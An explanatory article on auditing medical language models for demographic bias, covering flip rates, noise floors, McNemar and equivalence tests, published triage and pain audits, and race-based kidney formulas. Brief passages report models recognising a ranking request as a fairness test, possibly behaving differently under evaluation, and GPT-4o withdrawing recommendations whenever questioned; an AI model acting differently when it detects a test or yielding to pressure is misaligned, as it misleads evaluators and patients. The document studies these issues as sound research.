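It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. The mathematics shows why this fails. Let *p* be the probability that the model orders a scan for identity A, and *q* the probability for identity B. Two independent runs for A disagree if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse. The floors are therefore

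floor A = 2*p*(1 − *p*) and floor B = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

One run for A and one for B disagree with probability

expected flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Subtracting the average of the two floors from this leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*q* − *p*)². So

expected flip rate = (floor A + floor B) ÷ 2 + (*q* − *p*)².

Suppose the chance of a scan is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B. The floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The expected flip rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. A disparity of 10 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients, raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor, and detecting that increase would take thousands of cases.

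Measuring the floor for only one identity can hide a disparity. If the chance of a scan is 0.70 for identity A and 0.80 for identity B, the floor for A is 0.42. The expected flip rate between A and B is 0.38, which is below that floor despite the disparity of 10 percentage points. A tester should therefore measure the floor for both identities, separately for each decision. Even then, a flip rate no higher than the floor does not show that the model is fair.

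### Testing the direction

The flip rate discards the most useful information, which is who gained and who lost. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, a tester who runs 100 cases once for each identity should expect roughly these results:

| | B gets a scan | B gets no scan |
|---|---|---|
| **A gets a scan** | 12 | 18 |
| **A gets no scan** | 28 | 42 |

The decision flips in 46 cases, 28 in favour of B and 18 in favour of A. The difference is 10 per 100 cases, which equals the disparity. Noise alone would cause flips in each direction equally often.

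The McNemar test uses this fact. It ignores the cases in which both patients get the same decision and treats each flip as a coin toss. If *b* flips favour one identity and *c* the other, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*).

If identity made no difference, a *z* above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual. In this example, *z* is 10 ÷ √46 = 1.5, and a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 14% of the time. With 400 cases and the same proportions, *z* is 40 ÷ √184 = 2.9, and the probability falls to about 0.3%.

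The number of cases therefore determines a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For an expected flip rate *d* and a disparity δ, a formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the number of cases needed for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold:

*n* = [1.96*d* + 0.84√(*d*² − δ²(3 + *d*) ÷ 4)]² ÷ (*d*δ²).

With *d* = 0.46 and δ = 0.10, *n* is about 357 cases. If the disparity is 5 percentage points, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35, the tester needs nearly 1,400 cases. These have to be different cases, because running one vignette ten times gives more information about that vignette but little about others.

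Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the power of this approach by simulation, using their main model's actual probabilities. When they raised the chance of an action by 10 percentage points in every case, the test detected the effect 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When they instead raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a positive result only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. The test could therefore miss a model that undertreats women's chest pain and men's depression. To find such opposing effects, a tester has to run each case many times for each identity and estimate the difference case by case.

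The version of the McNemar test matters when there are few flips. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities and is conservative by design. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example in which doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a transplant. Eight children's results changed, seven for the worse and one for the better. The exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.070, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

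The researchers recommend the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here it gives 0.039. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios. However, no version can make up for a very small sample. With four flips, all in the same direction, the exact *p*-value is 2 ÷ 2⁴ = 0.125.

### Labels, names and dialects

A tester can state that a patient is Black, or suggest it through a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared these four cues in 14.8 million requests for health, salary or legal advice. In the health prompts, a user described symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor, in cases where race and sex should not matter. The study tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

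The group a model appeared to favour often depended on the cue. For each model and type of advice, the researchers noted which group was favoured under most cues. An individual cue gave the opposite result in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority result is not necessarily right, but two testers using different cues could easily have published opposite conclusions about the same model.

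If a test based on names finds no difference, the model may be fair, or it may not have connected the names with race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation.

Another reason is that cues carry other information. Dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request. One of the small models never predicted that a user was Black from African American English, yet its advice varied more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. The wording itself seems to have changed the advice. This would still harm people who write that way, but it is a different fault from racial prejudice. Names suggest social class as well as race, which is why *AgentFairBench* describes its lists of names as a coarse proxy.

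Young and Matthews suggest that explicit labels may reveal less bias than indirect cues, since developers train chatbots to be careful about race and sex. However, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports more bias when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person's text was in dialect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would produce and reporting the result for each, not just an average.

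A tester who uses names also needs more than one per group. Young and Matthews used two, and Google's Gemma 3 model gave one White man, Greg Baker, a lower pain rating than it gave any of the 15 other names. Patients of other identities scored on average 0.13 points higher than he did, but only 0.01 points higher than the other White man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the model would have appeared to favour every other group. The differences are small and the researchers did not test them formally, but a second name adds little work and guards against this mistake.

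### One patient at a time or side by side

A model can rate each patient separately or rank several together, for example to order a hospital waiting list. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it, but did find several ways a ranking test can mislead.

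When researchers showed five models the same application under four names, the models tied all four every time, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time in both situations. The ties could mean that the models recognised a test, or simply that identical applications deserve equal ranks. Either way, the ties don't show how the models would rank patients who differ. The researchers therefore also mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them, and the models then rarely described the request as a fairness test.

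Being listed first also raised an applicant's ranking by about 0.11 places. That is roughly twice the largest demographic difference, although the data were not sufficient to establish which effect was really larger. If a tester always lists the White patient first, this advantage will look like racial bias.

The researchers also made a mistake that others could repeat by pairing Black names with weaker applications more often in one part of the study. As a result, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants when the instructions were reworded. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. Every identity should appear equally often with every case, including in any smaller subset that the tester analyses separately.

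A tester can check whether the method works by planting a known bias in the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a difference of 0.50 in the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. The test could therefore detect a large bias in triage but could not reliably detect a small one.

### Matching the random choices

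Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Using the same seed for two patients removes some of the random variation between their responses. Young and Matthews found that this helped some model configurations but made almost no difference for half of the 22 that accepted a seed, including all those with extended reasoning switched on.

Matched seeds can also make results look like proof that identity had no effect. With names as the cue, Llama 3.2 changed its decision about strong opioids in 11.0% of identical reruns, which used different seeds, but in only 2.9% of comparisons between patients, which used the same seed. When the comparisons also used different seeds, that figure rose to 9.2%. The equation for the flip rate assumes independent runs, so only the 9.2% should be compared with the 11.0% floor.

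The baseline must also have as many runs as the test has patient versions. Suppose a model orders a scan with probability 0.1 for every patient. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but eight runs will include a disagreement 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸). A tester who tries eight identities and counts every case with any difference must therefore compare the result with eight runs of the same version. *AgentFairBench* warns that without such a correction, testers will mistake noise for bias.

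### Many comparisons, and what "no difference" means

Eight identities give seven comparisons with a reference patient. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. In Young and Matthews' study, Gemma's higher pain rating for Hispanic women had a *p*-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.103 after it.

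For their full set of 1,386 comparisons, they instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. This is less strict than trying to avoid even one false alarm, so it suits a broad search.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to find, particularly with few cases. Young and Matthews' first study had six vignettes, so the smallest possible *p*-value in their case-level test was 2 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.031. Multiplying this by seven to correct it gives 0.22, so no disparity, however large, could have been statistically significant after correction.

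A result that is not statistically significant may therefore mean only that the test was too small. In the example with 100 cases, 28 flips in one direction and 18 in the other, the difference was not significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no disparity to a very serious one.

In an equivalence test, the tester decides in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. With six vignettes, Young and Matthews could show that pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten, but they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points for strong opioids.

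The conclusion depends on the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margin from the earlier study of charitable aid, where the largest ranking penalty was 0.067 places. They could exclude a penalty of that size in hiring, but in triage their test could reliably detect only differences of 0.232 places or more. A medical tester should base the margin on how the difference would affect patients. For a scan that detects heart attacks, a margin of ten percentage points would allow a model to deny the scan to almost one more patient in ten from one group than from another.

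## What counterfactual patient tests have found

Counterfactual patient tests on medical models have produced mixed results. Some found that a model's advice changes with a patient's sexuality, housing or sex, while others found no detectable difference by race or sex. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests covered different models, decisions and groups of patients.

### Mental health referrals in emergency cases

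Mahmud Omar, who also led the review of 24 bias studies, led the largest audit with a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

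An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives results for each model. Each of its 500 invented cases had a control version that mentioned no identity and 23 versions that added a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "transgender woman". GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families answered four questions about each version.

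For each model and question, the researchers measured how far each group's average answer was from the control's, ignoring direction, then averaged those gaps. The table gives these averages as a percentage of the answer scale. For the two yes-or-no questions, on urgency and mental health, they are percentage points.

| Decision | Smallest average gap | Largest average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3 (GPT-4o) |
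| Which further tests? | 0.3 (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2 72B) |
| Send home, observe or admit? | 1.0 (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4 (Phi 3.5 mini) |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 2.2 (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0 (Qwen 2 72B) |

The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not measure the instability floor. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If 10% of a model's urgency decisions changed on a rerun, chance alone would produce an average gap of about

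0.8 × √(0.1 ÷ 500) = 0.011,

or 1.1 points. Most of the urgency gaps are not much bigger than that. Chance cannot explain a gap of 25 points, so the mental health result is much stronger evidence of bias than the other three.

The nine models recommended a mental health assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or the control. For unhoused patients, the increase was 41%. Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five models had switched to recommending an assessment and found no clinical reason for the assessment.

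The published paper's best-known figure is larger. Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes its finding that models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ people "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". This figure compares the models' recommendations with clinical need, not with their recommendations for other patients. Suppose doctors think 5% of patients need an assessment, and a model recommends one for 30% of transgender patients, six times the rate doctors consider necessary. If the model also recommends one for 28% of everyone else, it refers far too many patients overall but shows only a small bias.

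Some of the effect may also come from mentioning sexuality at all. In one case, a 45-year-old has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was gay or bisexual, and most also did so when the patient was heterosexual. As in the exam-question study, comparing labelled patients with an unlabelled control cannot rule out a reaction to the added detail itself. The higher rate for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones suggests that sexual orientation mattered too.

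Omar and colleagues then challenged GPT-4o about 40 of these recommendations. In 30 cases the model cited the patient's identity, often on the grounds that such patients are more vulnerable to mental illness, and it withdrew 20 of those recommendations. It gave no such reason for the other ten and withdrew four. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a university summary of the published paper, reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases. That probably overstates the effect, because the model may give way whenever someone questions it, and the preprint describes no comparison in which the researchers challenged sound recommendations.

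The audit also found that models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. This difference is a possible allocational harm, though it was much smaller than the one for mental health. On a four-step scale from no tests to advanced imaging, Qwen 2 72B placed high-income patients 0.22 steps above the control.

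A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern for digestive illness. The team gave ten models 100 cases, each in 34 versions. Mental health referral again varied most. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times the control's for Black unhoused patients and 1.50 times for Black transgender women. If the models referred 20% of control patients, these ratios would mean about 29% and 27%, which are clear differences but far smaller than sixfold.

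### Swapping women and men in triage

Omar and colleagues found only small differences in urgency. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) later examined urgency in more detail, with many more cases. It took 9,346 records from a Boston emergency department, added an invented first name to each, and made a second version of each with the opposite sex and a matching name. Five models then rated both versions on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

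The flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. The paper also reports the ratio of cases where the woman was rated less urgent to cases where the man was, and the last three columns below are calculated from that ratio.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate without name, age or sex | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 |
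| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models react to gender more than chance would explain, but their own figures make this doubtful for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. After the researchers removed the name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should have been identical, so any remaining flips must be noise. These three models flipped about as often as before, or more often. Removing age also made the cases vaguer, which may have made the models less stable, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the noise. The researchers reran identical cases only on Gemini, where 2 of 499 answers changed.

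The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias, because noise should favour women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44), and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.52). Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate but slightly favoured women. Ranking the models by flip rate would have put Nemotron far ahead of DeepSeek as the most biased.

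Chest pain produced the largest disparities. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10, a difference of roughly 7 percentage points if the eight types of complaint were about equally common, as the sampling intended. Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. The models may have learned this disparity from medical text, since doctors have also undertreated women with heart disease.

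The pattern by age fits that explanation less well. Among patients hospitalized with heart attacks, the gap in deaths between women and men was widest for younger patients. Gemini showed no bias against women under 45, but rated women over 65 as less urgent about twice as often as men of the same age. A tester who looked only for the known human pattern would have focused on younger women and might have missed this bias.

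Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated sex. In DeepSeek, changing only the stated sex still put women at a disadvantage (1.57 to 1), while changing only the name made no difference to the direction. In Gemini, the bias against women appeared only when both changed, which the researchers attribute to an interaction between the two. A simpler explanation may be that they ran Gemini's extra tests through a different online service from the main ones. That could have caused many of the flips, since the flip rate was 18% to 19% whether they changed the sex, changed the name or removed both.

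A French study found a bias of similar size. Young and Matthews describe work by Guerra-Adames and colleagues on more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital, in which a model gave the same case a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. Young and Matthews call their own effects much larger, but they compare ratios such as 2.15 with a percentage. If the French figure is in percentage points, it lies between Gemini's 1.7 and DeepSeek's 4.4.

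### Exam questions and Chinese models

Triage audits mostly show whether two patients get the same answer. FairMedQA uses exam-style questions, so it can also show whether the answer is right. According to the summary in Young and Matthews's pain audit, FairMedQA turned 801 vignettes into 4,806 counterfactual pairs and tested twelve models. Accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

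A gap of 19 points is far too large to be noise. If a tenth of a model's answers switched between right and wrong by chance, two groups answering the same 801 questions would typically differ by about 1.1 points. Chance would produce a larger gap between the best and worst of several groups, so a model with a 3-point gap may have little or no bias. Unlike most patients' messages, exam questions have one correct option and include all the necessary facts.

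Most of these audits use American categories of race and insurance. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three popular Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. Education affected the models' answers less often than the other four factors did. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. When the models wrote teaching cases, Baichuan left out ethnic minorities more than the other two did.

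The Chinese results show that the problem extends beyond American health care and that biases vary between tasks and models. A hospital in China could not rely on an American audit of Black and White patients to learn how a model treats uninsured patients or local minorities.

### Audits that found no difference

The pain audit is the most thorough of the null results. In its second, larger study, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with one reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a range of open models, but none of the most capable commercial models of late 2026. They rated pain and chose treatments for the six vignettes from the first study, and most also did so for 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a 2021 collection. The patients were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian men and women, identified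 by a label or by name.

Of 1,386 comparisons with a White man, 25 had a *p*-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There is strong evidence that pain ratings were nearly equal. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference was 0.17 points out of ten, and the researchers could show that 237 of 238 differences were smaller than a quarter of a point.

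The evidence on opioids is weaker. The Q-Pain cases narrowed the 20-point uncertainty left by the six vignettes, but it would still take a margin of 16 points for every comparison of opioid offers to count as equivalent. With a margin of 5 points, 170 of the 238 comparisons passed. In addition, nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, and a model that offers opioids to almost everyone has little room to favour any patient.

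A less strict correction, applied within each model separately, left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The tendency was weaker when only a name indicated race, which fits Young and Matthews' untested suggestion that training makes models careful about explicit labels.

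The February 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, also found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care. But it collected only 960 responses, 16 for each of 60 vignettes, and a test of this size could easily miss a difference that mattered to patients. If the responses were independent and split evenly between two groups, the 95% interval for the difference in a rate near 50% would extend about 6 percentage points either side. If a quarter of the vignettes were emergencies, the interval for emergencies alone would extend about 13 points either side. These widths are approximate because responses to the same vignette are not independent.

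### Why the audits disagree

Newer models may be less biased, and results on the Q-Pain cases provide some evidence for this. In the original Q-Pain tests, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients significantly differently by race and gender. The models in the 2026 audit answered the same cases without a detectable disadvantage for minority patients. Between those two studies, another team gave 40 real pain cases to GPT-4 and Gemini and found no effect of race or sex. The prompts and statistical methods also changed between these studies, but the trend is plausible because developers now train models to avoid overt prejudice.

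Model generation cannot fully explain the results. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the Gemini 2.5 Flash in the pain audit, yet it rated women with chest pain as less urgent than men. Whether a model treats patients equally can depend on the question.

The type of decision explains more. Omar and colleagues asked different questions about the same cases, using the same models and labels. The average gap was never more than 2.4% of the scale for urgency, tests or treatment, but reached 25% for mental health. The symptoms of a heart attack or a broken leg largely determine how urgent it is. Almost anyone might benefit from a mental health assessment, so other information about the patient can have more influence on the model's answer. Q-Pain's opioid question limits that influence more, because it specifies a drug and offers two doses.

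The choice of groups matters at least as much. In the same audit, patients labelled gay or lesbian, bisexual, transgender or unhoused received more mental health referrals. Race had only slight effects, on urgency and admission. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that compared models' priorities with what later happened to the patients. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

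Developers have probably worked harder to remove differences by race than by housing. Homelessness and psychiatric history can also be medically relevant, so a response can appropriately mention them, and this may make a harmful shift harder to notice. The pain audit varied only race and sex, so its null result can't be extended to unhoused patients or people with a psychiatric history. The ChatGPT Health evaluation did include barriers to care, but a patient who has trouble reaching a clinic is not necessarily homeless.

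The choice between explicit labels and names explains less of the difference between audits than one might expect. Omar and colleagues used labels and found large effects, while the pain audit used both and found no disadvantage with either. These results don't fit the expectation that models show less bias when given explicit labels than when given names. Indirect cues other than names could still matter. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) replaced stated identity with 32 facts about the patient, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and reports discriminatory triage.

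Noise explains many of the most alarming flip rates, including most of Nemotron's 43.8%. It does not explain the imbalance between 91 flips against women and 10 against men, or a 25-point gap in mental health referrals. The audits conflict much less once noise is set aside. Several models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, treated some patients differently when the decision left room for judgement or the label suggested social disadvantage. Different models showed no detectable disadvantage by race or sex in a short, well-defined task about pain.

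### Equal treatment can be equally bad

The null results are little evidence that a model is safe. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising people who needed emergency care to wait. Even if its error rate were the same for every race and gender, about half the emergency patients in each group would have received dangerous advice.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two chatbots and tests each on 100 emergencies from group A and 100 from group B. The first under-triages 52 patients in each group. The second under-triages 10 in group A and 18 in group B. If the group fairness test allows a gap of 5 percentage points between groups, the first chatbot passes and the second fails. But the first under-triages 104 patients in total and the second only 28, and group B is much safer with the second chatbot even though it treats group B worse than group A.

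*EQUITRIAGE* found that Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category when told to reason step by step. Women and men came out almost exactly equal, with as many flips in one direction as the other, because the model had nearly stopped distinguishing between patients. A triage nurse could not use its ratings to decide whom to see first. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini put only 1.6% of patients in the most urgent category, whereas nurses had put 16.8% there.

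In the pain audit, treatment recommendations differed little by race or sex but varied widely with the choice of model and how it was run. Llama 3.2 recommended the higher opioid dose for the White man in 93% of responses, and Gemma 3 did so in 6%. The same Gemma model recommended the higher dose 25 percentage points more often when it ran at higher numerical precision on a commercial service than on the researchers' own computer. The expert who wrote the cases chose the lower dose every time, though that choice is not a universal standard of care.

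The gap between groups still matters. If the second chatbot under-triages 10% of group A and 18% of group B when their symptoms are equally severe, it can evidently recognise such emergencies, and its developer should find out why it misses more of them in group B. Meanwhile, the hospital should still prefer it to the first chatbot.

Equal error rates can also cause unequal harm. Suppose a chatbot under-triages 52% of emergencies in both groups, but 80% of the patients in group A would go to a doctor anyway, compared with 40% in group B. Then the chatbot's mistakes leave 10% of group A's emergencies and 31% of group B's without timely care. For people who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor, lowering the error rate may do more good than closing a gap of a few percentage points between groups.

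## When patients should be treated differently

Most counterfactual patient tests count any change in a model's advice as a possible fault. This is appropriate when testing advice on pain relief for a broken wrist, which should not depend on the patient's race. But a patient's sex, age, ancestry or living conditions can change the correct answer, and in those cases a model that ignores them gives some patients worse care.

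Kidney function is a clear example because doctors estimate it with a formula. Muscles release a waste product called creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly. Women have less muscle than men on average, and older people have less than younger ones, so the same level is more worrying in them. For a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, the formula that American laboratories have used since 2021 gives these estimates:

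| Age | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83 | 62 |
| 70 | 65 | 49 |

The numbers are millilitres of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size. A value that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease, and only the 70-year-old woman's is below 60.

### How three fairness criteria fail

Invariance requires the same advice whichever group the patient belongs to, so a model that correctly warned the 70-year-old woman about her kidneys and correctly reassured the man would fail. Unawareness removes the patient's sex, which the model needs to choose the right column. A model that always used the men's column would be correct for every man but would miss the woman's disease.

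Treating patients identically is especially dangerous when one of them could be pregnant. Suppose a 28-year-old woman has pain low in her abdomen and feels faint. She urgently needs a pregnancy test because she may have an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A model that gave her the same advice it would give a man with those symptoms would pass a test of invariance, but she might die. The advice should depend on whether the patient could be pregnant, and the word "woman" is only a rough guide to that, since some transgender men can become pregnant and women without a womb cannot.

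Testers do not always allow for this. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns in medical questions and measured how similar GPT-4.1's explanations remained. Average similarity was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same content, and the paper called the least similar 5% a region of "reasoning instability". Findings that often appeared there included hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth in women) and a history of breast cancer. A model should reason differently about those when "she" becomes "he". The paper also did not compare repeated answers to the same version of a question, so part of the variation may be chance.

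The replicated distributions criterion, which requires a model's output to match real frequencies, depends on fair measurement of those frequencies. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* applied several formulas to the same American survey. With the 2009 formula, 6.8% of Black adults and 8.5% of White adults had low kidney function. With its 2021 replacement, the figures were 9.7% and 6.4%. The change of formula reverses which group has the higher rate, so a model that matched the 2009 figures would fail against the 2021 figures.

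### Race in the formulas

The two formulas disagree mainly because the older one multiplied every Black patient's result by 1.159. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces this practice to a 1999 formula, whose developers justified it by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. The multiplier could make kidneys look healthier than they were. In the US, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and could not yet start.

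This is race-based medicine, which treats a social category as if it were a biological measurement. Using ancestry to decide whom to test is different, because the test result then determines the treatment. For example, a gene variant that is more common in parts of Asia makes the epilepsy drug carbamazepine far more likely to cause a dangerous skin reaction, so doctors test patients with ancestors from those areas before prescribing it. The kidney multiplier, by contrast, changed the test result based on race, without measuring anyone's muscle.

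In 2021 a consensus statement recommended kidney function formulas that leave out race because, as Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, race is a sociocultural construct and not a biological variable. In a large Amsterdam cohort, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the new formula classified more people of African descent as having kidney disease but did not improve diagnosis or prediction overall.

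Some researchers still defend the multiplier. Williams (2025), in *Comment on "Kidney Function and Incident Stroke and Dementia"*, looked at African Americans whom the new formula moved below 60 and concludes that the reclassification was unwarranted. This group developed dementia at a rate of 11.4 per 1,000 person-years, closer to the 5.6 among those who stayed above 60 than to the 23.3 among those below 60 on both formulas. But 11.4 is still double 5.6, so the new formula may have identified some people at real risk. The group's stroke rate supports Williams better, because it was no higher than that of people who stayed above 60.

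A formula that leaves out race can still contain assumptions about race. Doctors judge a breathing test by comparing the patient with a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently they often matched by race too, which set a lower standard for Black patients. Suppose the old standards were 3.5 litres for a White man and 3.0 for a Black man. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, calculate that the new race-averaged standard is 62% of the way up from the Black figure to the White one, or about 3.3 litres in this example. Using this standard therefore assumes that pollution, hazardous work and other harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap, whether or not they did.

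The purpose of a lung test also matters. A 1978 US safety rule for cotton workers required a correction for race so that employers would not reject healthy Black applicants. In a clinic, the same kind of correction can make a sick Black patient's lungs look normal. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, two medical societies kept race in calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much, which the societies considered unfair to underserved patients. Someone testing a model therefore cannot treat every use of race as an error and has to check the current guideline for each calculation.

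### Do models still practise race-based medicine?

For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude in mid-2023. They asked each model nine questions, repeating each question five times. Two physicians checked all 45 answers from each model for discredited claims about race and found some in every model's answers.

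All four models gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness, but none claimed that White people have larger brains. On pain thresholds, GPT-4 answered correctly in all five runs, while some of Claude's answers described a biological difference that does not exist. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods but not less familiar ones.

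The kidney and lung questions matter most for testers. Models gave race-based lung figures only when the question mentioned a Black patient, so a counterfactual test could detect the problem. But ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old kidney formula whether or not the question mentioned race. Both models could pass a test that only added or removed the word "Black", because their answers might not change. To find this error, testers have to compare the answers with current guidelines.

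Human graders can miss this bias too. Pfohl and colleagues put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2. The model handled lung capacity correctly but recommended kidney calculators that include race, and most raters did not report bias in those answers.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, later measured the size of the effect. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or White), and asked three models to estimate each one's kidney function. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the medical one:

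estimate = creatinine terms × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black).

A model that ignores race has an ε of 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.008. GPT-4's was 1.153, almost exactly the old multiplier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.227, larger than any multiplier the formula used. GPT-4 also overestimated kidney function in general. Its estimates averaged 111.7, compared with 92.7 from the 2021 formula, so removing its racial adjustment would not have made them safe.

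These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may no longer use the multiplier. The method is easy to repeat on a current model, and it separates the appropriate adjustments, for age and sex, from the inappropriate multiplier.

### Patients that models invent

A model can also exaggerate a real difference. Zack and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write patient cases for 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and sex with American statistics. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. The two models each wrote 1,000 cases per condition, for a combined total of 36,000.

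The next table gives the difference between each group's share of the invented patients and its real share, in percentage points. The first number is the median across the 18 conditions, and the range is in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
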